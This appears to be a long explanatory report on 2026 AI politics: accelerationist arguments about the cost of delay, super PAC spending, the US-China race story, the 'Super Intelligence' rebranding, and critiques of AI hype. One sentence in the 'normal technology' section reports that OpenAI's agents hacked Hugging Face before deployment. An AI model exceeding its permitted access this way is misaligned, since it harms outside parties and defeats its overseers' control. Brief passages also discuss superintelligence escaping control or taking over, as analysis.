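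Other supporters dropped most of the physics. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, described the movement as technological optimism and said it cared about "creating as much human abundance as possible". This is the version that fits the abundance story. Xenogothic's *Effective Accelerationism* (2023), written by a member of an older accelerationist scene, mocked it as accelerationism for centrists.

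### How delay becomes killing

Andreessen argues that any slowing of AI will cause deaths, and that it is "a form of murder" to let people die when a blocked AI would have saved them. He predicts a benefit, counts its absence as deaths, and holds whoever caused the slowdown responsible for them.

The accusation of murder is the easiest part to attack, since murder requires an intention to kill, but a delay can still deserve blame. How much depends on what the delay was for and how much danger it removed. An official who knew that a drug was safe and effective and left it in a drawer for a year would deserve a good deal of blame, much more than one who spent the year testing it.

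Fortune (2023) replied to the manifesto by asking whether anyone seriously wanted to slow AI in science and medicine, and what Andreessen made of the lives that AI might end. The first question only partly answers him, because even a treaty that spared existing safe uses of AI, such as MIRI's draft, might well stop companies from building the machines Amodei describes, which could do a biologist's whole job. The second question is harder for Andreessen, because he does not count the deaths AI might cause.

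Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI would save 10 million lives a year once it arrived, so a year's delay would lose 10 million lives. Suppose also that AI might kill all 8 billion people, and that researchers could use the extra year to make this less likely. On average, the delay would save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.125 percentage points, or 1 in 800 (10 million divided by 8 billion).

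| Lives AI would save each year | Length of delay | Lives lost to the delay | Cut in the chance of extinction needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 year | 1 million | 0.0125 percentage points |
| 10 million | 1 year | 10 million | 0.125 points |
| 10 million | 10 years | 100 million | 1.25 points |
| 60 million | 1 year | 60 million | 0.75 points |
| 60 million | 10 years | 600 million | 7.5 points |

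The projected benefit matters, but AI cannot save more people than would otherwise die, which is about 60 million a year. Even if it saved all of them, a cut in risk of less than one percentage point would be enough to justify a one-year delay. Longer delays are harder to justify, and each added year probably reduces risk by less than the year before.

If the benefit stays at 10 million lives and the delay at one year, the result depends on the chance of catastrophe and how much the delay reduces it. If the chance is 5%, the median answer in the AI Impacts survey, and the delay removes a tenth of it, the delay saves 40 million lives on average and loses 10 million. If the chance is 0.1%, even removing all of it would save only 8 million, so the delay is a mistake. And if the extra year would do nothing to make AI safer, the delay only loses lives, whether the chance is 0.1% or 50%.

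So the conclusion depends mostly on how much a delay would reduce the danger. Many accelerationists think an AI takeover is so unlikely that a delay would barely reduce the risk, and if they are right, the rest of their argument largely follows. Andreessen doesn't estimate the reduction, and his claim about murder holds only if it is close to zero. But people who want a slowdown often don't estimate it either, even though a high probability of doom is a reason to wait only if waiting would lower it. Amodei's case for slowing down now, but not in 2023, at least addresses whether waiting would help.

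The sum leaves out several things. Counting future generations would make extinction a far greater loss, particularly for Andreessen, who hopes for a population of 50 billion or more. Counting much longer lifespans would change the result little, since extinction would take those extra years from everyone. A delay in one country might let a less careful rival, such as China, get ahead, which could increase the danger. People's interests also differ. A 75-year-old with cancer might reasonably accept a faster timetable than her granddaughter would.

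### Leading the Future and the 2026 elections

Andreessen and his business partner, Ben Horowitz, each gave $25 million to the super PAC Leading the Future, according to Stan's *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). A super PAC may raise unlimited money to promote or attack candidates so long as it works independently of them. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among its largest donors. By April 2026, the group and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

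A smaller network, Public First, campaigned for stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's nonprofit arm but, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), barred it from spending the money on elections. Amodei personally gave Public First $1 million, so money from the AI industry funded both sides.

Voters who saw the ads would have learned little about abundance. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) analysed more than 300 online video campaigns and found that the ads often did not mention AI. In Utah, Leading the Future's Democratic arm, Think Big, praised a candidate who "fought back against MAGA". In Texas, its Republican arm, American Mission, promoted a "MAGA warrior". Public First's affiliates also ran ads for and against Trump's politics, depending on the audience. The Texas Tribune (2026) noted that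 polls showed most voters were sceptical of AI. The ads usually came no closer to discussing it than an American Mission commercial the newspaper cited, which said its candidate would "promote and advance American innovation", back the police and make life more affordable.

The network left the argument about policy to a separate group, Build American AI, which ran issue advertisements that also said little about cures. According to Transformer's *How to buy an AI 'grassroots' movement*, several of the advertisements opposed "state-by-state AI rules", and the group's website offered a template letter for asking legislators to "clear away unnecessary regulations".

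The cost of delay did come up in the most expensive fight. Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, ran in a Democratic primary for Congress in June. Common Dreams reported that Joe Lonsdale, one of Leading the Future's backers, accused him of wanting to "harass and slow us down, and make us lose to China". Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

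Elsewhere, most of Leading the Future's candidates have won. When the Office of Rep. Lieu posted a tally, 25 of the 28 candidates the group backed had won their primaries and one had lost. But super PACs can improve their records by backing candidates who would win anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows how much this matters for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC that served as a model for the AI groups. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

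In the general election, both AI networks mostly avoided close races. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to such races. The most Leading the Future spent on a competitive seat was $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Most other Republicans whom either network supported in close races also lost, but Democrats did well generally and won control of Congress, so the defeats are weak evidence about the effect of AI money. Altman had concluded in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

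None of this tests whether the abundance story persuades people, because the campaigns hardly told it. The donors' reluctance is some evidence that their consultants expected it to fail, at least in an election year. Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures that night. But a person can want a cure for cancer and still not want a data centre next door, and the measures covered only data centres.

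## The race with China

Joe Lonsdale was telling the race story when he said that Alex Bores would make America "lose to China". In this story, people judge every AI law by whether it helps or hurts America's lead over China. American officials began to worry about that lead in 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts that in the same year Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and argued that his company would need billions of dollars of public money to compete. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people. One official later concluded that Altman had been making a sales pitch.

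The story of a race with China is now official US policy. In January 2025 President Trump signed an order that commits the United States to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2025). His November 2025 order describes America as "in a race for global technology dominance" (Ballotpedia, *Executive Order*, 2025).

### The case for staying ahead

The most ambitious argument for racing comes from people who expect superintelligence soon. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls it the "dominance doctrine" and sets out its steps. Co-author Andrea Miotti of ControlAI campaigns against racing, but the paper relies on the words of the doctrine's supporters.

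The argument is that rivals can copy the leader and catch up only until AI can do most of the work of improving AI. After that, the leader's AI improves itself faster than anyone else's, so the gap widens. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who popularised the argument in his 2024 essay "Situational Awareness", wrote that "a lead of mere months could be decisive". The leader could then use its AI to build drone swarms and missile defences that blunt a nuclear attack, and to hack a rival's systems so that it can't retaliate. This would let it force every other country to give up its AI programme. Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors warn against an all-out race, but they also think the only country with superintelligence might overpower its rivals as completely as the conquistadors overpowered the Aztecs.

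A more modest version of the race argument treats AI like electricity and doesn't depend on superintelligence. In this view, AI makes a country richer and its army stronger, and foreigners who build on that country's chips and models come to depend on it. David Sacks, when he was the White House's AI adviser, said that winning meant "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has argued that the real threat to AI safety is letting another country set the global standard.

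Both versions rightly point out that an American law doesn't bind a Chinese laboratory. Aschenbrenner added that a country with a healthy lead could "cash in" part of it to make its AI safe, whereas a country level with its rival could not risk slowing down. This is probably the best reply to people who fear extinction, because it presents the lead as a way to be careful. But the leader has to be willing to give up some of its lead, and a government that believes a few months could be decisive has a strong reason never to do so. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) observe in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would pursue the goals people want.

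Some scholars also doubt that anyone could win so completely. The political scientist James Fearon argues that nuclear powers could protect their weapons with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Others think spies would soon steal any advantage.

### How talk of a race can start one

Stephen Cave, who studies stories about AI, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, warned in a 2018 paper that talk of a race could do harm even if no race existed. Ó hÉigeartaigh developed the point in his 2025 paper "The Most Dangerous Fiction". The harm happens at home and abroad.

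In American policy debates, a safety rule that takes time to follow can look like an advantage for China. "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer. Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that limits on innovation in areas such as facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones. In 2024 a website funded by Andreessen Horowitz carried a warning that SB 1047, a California bill that required safety tests for powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's 2025 submission on Trump's AI plan mentions China more than 30 times, including as a reason to relax copyright law.

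Politicians constantly hear the argument that America must not lose the AI race to China, but it is hard to find a decision that was clearly made because of it. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Its supporters argued that America would otherwise lose to China, but the ban never became law. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047, but his main stated objection was that it covered only the largest models.

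In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) calls the argument the "Regulation Sacrifice" and says it assumes that a lead lasts, that rules slow companies down a lot, and that getting ahead makes a country safer. He disputes the first assumption by reporting that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. If so, skipping safety tests to save a few months would not produce much of a lead. But a small gap also means that America could lose its lead quickly by pausing, which is what supporters of the race fear, and according to the dominance doctrine, leads will start to last only once AI does the research. Abiri disputes the second assumption by pointing out that well-designed rules can encourage innovation, though much of the research on this is about environmental rules, which may work differently. His third objection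 seems the strongest. Without oversight, AI that helps people make biological weapons would spread to America's enemies too, so a country could win the race and end up in more danger.

The American and Chinese governments each have to guess what the other is doing. Rendall and colleagues note that AI systems can't be counted like planes or missiles, and that tests of what they can do are often wrong. Speeches and spending therefore matter more as evidence. In the summer of 2025, Samm Sacks was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the White House published its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant remarked that this made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is only one anecdote, but it illustrates how one government's rhetoric can make it harder to argue for caution in the other country.

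A race has begun with a mistake before. In the 1960 presidential campaign, John F. Kennedy warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. Satellite photographs soon showed that America was ahead, but it still built about a thousand Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union had caught up by around the end of the decade.

A small game shows why beliefs can matter so much. The made-up numbers below give the value of each outcome to the United States.

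| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **America holds back** | 10 | 0 |
| **America races** | 8 | 4 |

Suppose shared restraint is worth 10 to each country, racing alone 8, both racing 4, and holding back alone 0. Racing alone is worth a little less than shared restraint because a hurried superintelligence might escape everyone's control. If American leaders think China is 80% likely to hold back, they should hold back too, since that is worth 8 on average and racing 7.2. If they think it is 50% likely, they should race, since holding back is worth 5 and racing 6. The break-even point is two-thirds. A few belligerent speeches could push American leaders' trust below that point even if neither country had built anything new, and China's leaders would be making the same calculation about America.

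But if winning alone is worth 12, racing is better whatever China does, and trust makes no difference. The choice therefore depends largely on whether a country would be better off winning the race than agreeing with its rival to slow down. Aschenbrenner thought America could win and stay in control of what it built. Rendall and colleagues think the machine might end up in charge, in which case neither country would have won.

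### Is China racing?

China wants powerful AI. Its 2017 plan, quoted by the Lowy Institute, calls for integrating AI with "the economy, society and national defence" and increasing China's "comprehensive national power". An American reader could reasonably take that as a challenge.

According to Transformer, China's AI+ Initiative, the most comprehensive statement of its AI strategy, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The initiative aims to get factories, hospitals and other ordinary users to adopt AI, mainly to help the economy and cope with an ageing population. China's five-year plan, released in March 2026, does mention AGI, but promises only to "explore development paths" for it. The country's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity. The government also hasn't gathered the country's computing power into one place, as it would probably have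 to do for a serious state project to build AGI.

In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues reached a similar conclusion, that China does not seem, at least in public, to be trying to beat America to superintelligence. They quote Ó hÉigeartaigh, who calls the story of such a race "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". These sources are not independent. Ó hÉigeartaigh also co-wrote the research behind Transformer's article, and Transformer's main funder is a foundation that works on global catastrophic risks. Rendall and colleagues add that Washington isn't behaving consistently either. It has allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which is odd if superintelligence will decide who rules the world.

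Some evidence points the other way. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba all say they want to build AGI, and Alibaba's head has called it the company's primary objective. Trump said on television in November that President Xi Jinping was "all in to SI", using his new name for AI (Inside the Suits, *The government stops saying AI*, 2026). His remark is weak evidence because he had strong reasons to make it. A secret programme would also not appear in public plans.

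China may be holding back from pursuing superintelligence because it has to. It has fewer advanced chips than America, partly because of American export controls. Kwan Yee Ng, who works on AI governance in Beijing, says that spreading existing AI through industry suits China's strengths. If China would pursue superintelligence with more chips, its current restraint is partly a success for supporters of the controls, and it could end.

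The evidence so far fits a contest over industry, influence and military strength much better than a sprint to superintelligence. Even a month spent on safety tests could matter a great deal if whoever builds superintelligence first rules the world, but it hardly matters if the contest is over how widely each country uses AI during the next twenty years. Politicians often describe this longer contest but demand haste that only a sprint to superintelligence would justify.

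Too much caution could still set America back in the slower contest to adopt AI. The Lowy Institute article argues that Western governments talk about AI mainly as a risk, which leaves hospitals and schools unsure what they may use, while Chinese institutions are clearly told to adopt it. The article is based on conversations with 25 professionals in three countries, so its conclusion is tentative.

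### "Super Intelligence" and Frankenstein

In September 2026 the AI companies themselves put pressure on the race story. Amodei was asking for a slower pace, and Jacob Coxon had just left Anthropic, warning that everyone's lives were at risk. On 14 September Trump dismissed the concerns as a "hoax" and a "SICK conspiracy", according to Global News' *Trump calls recent concerns about AI risks a “hoax”* (2026).

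Vice President JD Vance took a different line and criticized AI companies for seeking regulation. Early that month, he had spoken of a "spiritual dark energy" around AI, Lotz (2026) reported in *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI*. In a clip posted by Rupar (2026), he said he felt "a little bit weird" about AI companies begging the government to regulate them, which seemed to him "a bit of a trojan horse". He also told them not to build "Frankenstein" and then ask for regulation, according to Times of Oman's *Don’t build 'Frankenstein' and then ask for government regulation* (2026). The Greek broadcaster Skai put this more bluntly in a headline, "If you are building Frankenstein, stop". But Vance opposed a slowdown and thought Americans "should not be scared", Sunil (2026) reported in *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development*.

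In his remark, Vance blames the inventor, as Mary Shelley does in *Frankenstein*. This lets him share the public's unease about AI while rejecting the companies' proposed remedy. Galbraith (2026), in *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028*, calls this a "half-skeptical act". It is fair to ask why anyone would keep building something they consider so dangerous. The companies answer that if one of them stops, its rivals will carry on. The administration uses the same reasoning about China to explain why the US shouldn't slow down, so Vance can't easily ignore it when it comes from companies.

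A week later, at the United Nations on 22 September, Trump rejected any "globalist scheme of control" for AI, announced that its official name would be "Super Intelligence", and declared, "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" Merchant (2026) points out in *The AI extinction narrative is winning out* that the old name was also marketing. John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined "artificial intelligence" in the 1950s, later said he did so because he was trying to get money for a summer study.

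On 29 September, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in letters, reports, websites and policy documents. He had earlier held a vote on his social network, in which "super intelligence" beat "superior intelligence" with 65% of more than 50,000 votes. Wiley Rein's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), an alert from a Washington law firm, explains that the order changed little in law. Existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording. The order defines Super Intelligence the way federal law already defines artificial intelligence, as any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people set, which probably includes email spam filters. Trump's science adviser had 60 days to propose a new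 legal definition, but only Congress can enact one.

Trump and his officials gave several reasons for renaming AI "super intelligence". *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump thought "artificial" made the technology sound fake, and that the White House objected to the suggestion that AI merely copies human thinking. According to the order, today's systems go far beyond what people imagined when the old name came into use. Politico, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026), described the order as an attempt to rebrand AI "amid calls to rein in its development". This is plausible, because Trump had attacked those calls when he announced the name.

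On paper this is a pure case of equivalence framing, because the name changed but the definition did not. But "superintelligence" was already the name for the machine that Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty to ban. If the government's usage catches on, a proposal to ban superintelligence might sound like a proposal to ban chatbots, which would help the race story. The new usage might also make chatbots sound more dangerous. Trump said in December that the technology "might be too super" at times and that "we have to be a little bit careful". Nobody seems to have tested these effects by asking two random groups the same question with different names.

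The new name has spread unevenly. Inside the Suits counted 45 uses of "AI" on the government's AI.gov website on 2 October and none on 29 October. But *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that State Department and Energy Department pages used both names in December, although Trump had called people who still say "artificial intelligence" "the enemy". Newsom ordered California's agencies to keep the old term. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, promised that Congress would use the new one only for systems that come close to deserving it.

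### Does the public accept the story?

Researchers were testing messages about an AI race well before ChatGPT. In *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a 2019 report by Zhang and Dafoe, Americans first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race with China was beginning. Some then read one of three short news articles, chosen at random. One quoted a national security official who wanted heavy investment to stay ahead of China. Another quoted Elon Musk on the risk that an arms race would lead to catastrophic war. The third gave the same warning but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

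Everyone then rated how much they agreed with two statements. The first was that America should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, "even if doing so may exacerbate the AI arms race". The second was that America should work hard to cooperate with China, "even if doing so requires giving up some of the U.S.'s advantages". On average, people weakly agreed with both. The correlation between their answers was only −0.05, so people who supported one were hardly less likely to support the other.

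Neither the call to stay ahead of China nor Hawking's appeal had a clear effect. Zhang and Dafoe report that Musk's warning reduced support for military investment by 27%. Testing three articles against two statements gave them six chances to find an effect, so finding one is not very strong evidence. They also could not measure how the race story affects people who have never heard it, because even the group that read no article was told that a race was beginning. The experiment is now mostly useful as a warning about polls, since people will endorse both beating China and cooperating with it if nobody makes them choose.

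Recent polls fit that pattern. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) and Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) both report how important people think American leadership is, without mentioning any tradeoff. Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* describes a poll by his firm, Change Research, that made voters choose between AI safety and keeping up with China.

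| Poll | Question, in substance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, spring 2025, 2,000 adults | From 0 to 10, how important is it for the US to be the world leader in AI development and use? | 37% chose 10; 72% chose 6 or more |
| Pew Research Center, June 2026, 3,488 adults | How important is it for the US to be the world's leader in developing AI? | 43% extremely or very; 34% somewhat; 22% not too or not at all |
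| Change Research, April 2026, 2,702 registered voters | Would you rather have stricter rules for AI, even if that might give China the lead? | A majority chose stricter rules |

RAND's answer to whether Americans see AI as a race they must win was "a resounding yes". Support looks weaker in Pew's similar question, but much of the difference depends on which answers are counted. If "somewhat important" is included, 77% of Pew's respondents care about leading, close to RAND's 72%. Responses to Pew also varied widely by age and party. American leadership was extremely or very important to 56% of people aged 65 and over but 26% of those under 30, and to 54% of Republicans but 34% of Democrats.

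Pew also found that 36% of Americans think China is more advanced in AI, while only 12% think America is. Most voters still preferred stricter rules when Change Research stated the trade-off, and even among Republicans more wanted regulation than opposed it. Its March 2025 poll had found majorities both for keeping America's lead and for stricter rules that might make American companies less competitive. Voters seem to care about the race, but less than they care about safety.

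That conclusion needs some caution because Swartz summarises the April question instead of quoting it, and "a majority" could mean 51% or 80%. Voters in his poll were also asked to accept losing a lead, which is rather abstract. Aschenbrenner argues that the loser might be defenceless against a Chinese government that could dictate terms to it. Spelling this out in the question would probably increase support for racing, and mentioning the risk of losing control of AI would probably reduce it, but none of these polls included either.

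## The view that talk of all-powerful AI serves its makers

People who warn of extinction, promise abundance or want to beat China all agree that AI is or soon will be enormously powerful. Some critics think the public should doubt this claim. They point out that a few companies profit whenever anyone repeats it, whether as a promise or a warning.

### One story with two endings

In February 2021 Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's sales claims as fact. The company says its product can do amazing things, and the critic, without checking, says it can do terrible things. Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* gives an example from the writer Cory Doctorow. Mark Zuckerberg wants investors to believe that Meta is amazingly good at making people buy things, so anyone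 who denounces its advertising as a "mind-control ray" helps him raise money.

Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* applied the idea to AI. When researchers and executives signed the one-sentence statement on extinction in 2023, Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning* suggested that the statement "might be more of the same hype". The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna made the case in their book *The AI Con* (2025). They regard "AI" as mostly a marketing term for a loose collection of automation tools, and a chatbot as a machine that produces plausible text without understanding it. They see "boosters" and "doomers" as alike, because both present AI as inevitable and all-powerful.

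In its strongest form, the argument is that prophecies of doom and prophecies of utopia both imply to the public that the product is immensely powerful, and that hardly anyone except its makers understands it well enough to control it. Investors who believe either prophecy have a reason to buy shares, and legislators who believe either have a reason to ask the makers for advice. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) describes the result as a story in which godlike AI is inevitable and only the "prophets" who build it can keep humanity safe.

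In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the watchdog AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp add that extinction is a convenient risk for a company to worry about. If AI stays under control, the company's profits are safe, and if it doesn't, nobody will be left to care about profits. By contrast, a company that admits its chatbot manipulates users might have to pay for it next year. This argument leaves out the possibility that a government believes the warning and responds with a ban or a long pause, which would cost the companies a lot of money well before any catastrophe.

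The argument became prominent again in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and another researcher there, Evan Hubinger, put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade above 10%. Merchant wrote that the extinction story was beating Trump's nationalist one and left Anthropic and OpenAI "poised for maximal profit". Serazio (2026), who studies media at Boston College, explained the commercial logic in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, writing, "If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails". Coxon had insisted that his warning was not a marketing stunt, but Serazio replied that it could be both alarm and advertising, "intentional or not". Conservatives made a similar complaint. The full headline of the Daily Wire's *Only a few people win from AI hysteria* adds that everyone else loses.

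The claim that doom and utopia are the same story is about half right. Both assume that AI will be enormously powerful, but only some versions treat its makers as indispensable. Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody can control a superintelligence, least of all the AI companies, and they want a treaty that would stop those companies from building one. The claim fits Amodei much better, since he thinks careful companies should stay at the front of AI development.

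### Is AI weaker than its makers say?

Critics often conflate the claim that AI is weak and its makers oversell it with the claim that frightening talk about AI moves money and authority to a few firms. The second claim could be true even if the first is false, so they need to be tested separately.

The first claim is wrong as a description of AI in late 2026. AI agents often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in May that its model Claude had written 80% of the code the company was adding to its own software. Bender and Hanna may still be right that a language model understands nothing, which is partly a philosophical question, but a machine that can do all this is powerful whether or not it understands.

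Vinsel's idea of criti-hype applies only when the sales pitch is false. If Meta could make people buy anything, critics who say it has a mind-control ray would be giving the public a useful warning.

Companies do oversell particular products. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, explains one way this happens. An agent that scores 70% on a test might succeed every time on 70% of the tasks, in which case a business can safely give it those tasks. Or it might fail unpredictably 30% of the time on any task, which makes it nearly useless without supervision. Both agents would score 70% on the tests his team examined, so a firm that dismisses its bookkeepers because of a test score has probably trusted advertising too much. The team also found that over about two years, accuracy rose sharply while reliability rose by only five or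 ten percentage points.

Other critics accept that AI is useful but deny that superintelligence is coming. Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, writes that Anthropic and OpenAI have no idea how to build it. Some hope that AI will work it out by improving itself, an idea he dismisses as a trope from the 1960s. The machine-learning pioneer Michael I. Jordan told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that "superintelligence" is a science-fiction term.

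AI is already helping to build its successors, so self-improvement is no longer only a trope. Salvaggio, himself sceptical, describes a November report on Anthropic by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast over the past year as before, and attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI's help with writing code, though it stressed its uncertainty. This is a long way from a runaway process, but it is unclear how far it will go.

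Nobody knows whether AI will cause human extinction, and sceptics can fairly say that people who expect it often write as if they knew. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. They found many bold claims with little support, including speculative calculations of tipping points, according to a 2026 summary by Human-IST at the University of Fribourg. The psychologist Steven Pinker also attacks the forecast itself in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), singling out the ending of *AI 2027* in which a superintelligence cures most diseases and ends poverty before it turns on people. These arguments are about AI itself, and their strength doesn't depend on whether companies such as Anthropic profit from fear.

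### AI as a "normal technology"

Readers often mistake the view of Narayanan and his colleague Sayash Kapoor for the claim that AI is weak. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) rejects utopia and doom because both treat AI as "akin to a separate species". They use "normal" to mean like electricity or the internet, which changed nearly everything. "We're not AI skeptics," Narayanan told a conference in July 2026, where he compared AI's likely effect to that of the industrial revolution. Morris's *VET* (2026), a framework for sorting talk about AI, sensibly lists "AI Denial" and "AI Normalcy" as separate narratives, alongside hype and doom.

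Their theory divides the process by which AI changes society into four stages. Researchers improve the models, companies turn them into products, early users learn what the products are good for, and finally organisations and laws change to suit them. The last stage takes decades. When factory owners first replaced their steam engines with electric generators, the results were disappointing. It took about 40 years for them to see that they could deliver electricity wherever a machine was needed, which let them rearrange the whole factory around an assembly line. Narayanan sees something similar in programming. AI has made writing code much faster, but that was perhaps a third of the work. People still have to decide what to build and take responsibility for the result.

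If this is right, the makers of AI are much less important than either prophecy suggests. Narayanan observes that nobody expected the electric utility to work out how factories should be reorganised. He also denies that an AI able to build its own successor would automatically become all-powerful. It would still need clinical trials to test a cancer drug, and those often involve thousands of patients and take 10 to 15 years.

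The theory is less convincing about AI's dangers than about its effect on jobs. The journalist Derek Thompson accepted its economic half but thought AI's risks might justify extraordinary government action. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adapt. They rely instead on resilience, or making society harder to hurt. For example, governments could pay experts to find security holes in hospitals and power grids, or screen orders for synthetic DNA more carefully.

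They oppose licensing because they think it would fail and lead to ever wider controls. Rival models and freely downloadable ones catch up with the best within months. To keep dangerous abilities out of circulation, a government would therefore have to restrict open models, then approve each new release, and perhaps control where researchers travel. A cheap new training method could still defeat these controls.

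Events in 2026 have made the theory harder to defend. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face before anyone had deployed them, although Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) had written in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it.

Narayanan and Kapoor have also shifted on self-improvement. In the 2025 guide they said their argument would hold even if AI began to improve itself. By July 2026 Narayanan was saying that it holds "unless and until" something like self-improvement breaks the pattern. In a later note on a chart of Anthropic's automated work, he saw no sign of an intelligence explosion. But he thought a fully closed loop, in which AI builds better AI with no people involved, could cause humans to lose control, and he called it a better target for regulation than computing power. He is therefore closer to the people he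 argues with than readers would expect from the word "normal", although he wants to regulate one process rather than stop superintelligence altogether, as they do.

Some critics dislike the word "normal" for a different reason. Watters (2026) rejected the label in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk on AI in education. People can easily hear "normal" as advice to get used to something, and a teacher who wants AI out of the classroom doesn't want to get used to it.

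### Who gains money and authority

If anything, the claim about money and authority depends on AI being powerful, because controlling technology that doesn't work brings little power. Critics who call AI a con therefore weaken their own best argument. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* avoids this mistake by asking why private companies should have so much power over the future, "whether or not" AI leads to extinction.

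Salvaggio reports that Anthropic was seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion when it prepared to sell shares to the public in November. Nobody seems to have measured how much of that figure, if any, comes from fear of AI. Fast-growing sales could also lead investors to value a company very highly.

The evidence about authority is better. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, complains that journalists treated Coxon and Hubinger as experts on human extinction because they worked at Anthropic. When Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's 10% figure was "not unreasonable", the presenter could only answer "Wow. Oh my god." Ball quotes Bender on "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". Ball and Bender have a point, because someone who trains language models knows a lot about what the next one may do but has no special knowledge of biological weapons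 or how governments behave in a crisis.

Ball goes too far when he blames the industry for the story. The mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion" in 1965, and Ball himself mentions the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, finds it suspicious that the warnings returned just before the companies sold shares. But he also notes that the worry is old and helped motivate many of the people who later founded the laboratories.

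Whether warnings about AI concentrate power depends mostly on the remedy. Licensing could concentrate power in the companies that sell models, because freely downloadable models compete with theirs and would be the hardest to license. The laboratories' plan to agree on a pace among themselves could do the same, since competition law normally stops rivals from agreeing to slow down, and the laboratories want help with that obstacle. A ban would have the opposite effect. A remedy may also give power to the government instead of the companies. Narayanan and Kapoor fear this kind of state control and cite the designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk as an example.

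### Sacks's accusation

In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay that compared humanity to a child who is afraid of shapes in a dark bedroom, turns on the light and finds that the creatures are real. He said AI was "more akin to something grown than something made", because companies train systems they do not fully understand.

David Sacks replied from the White House that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

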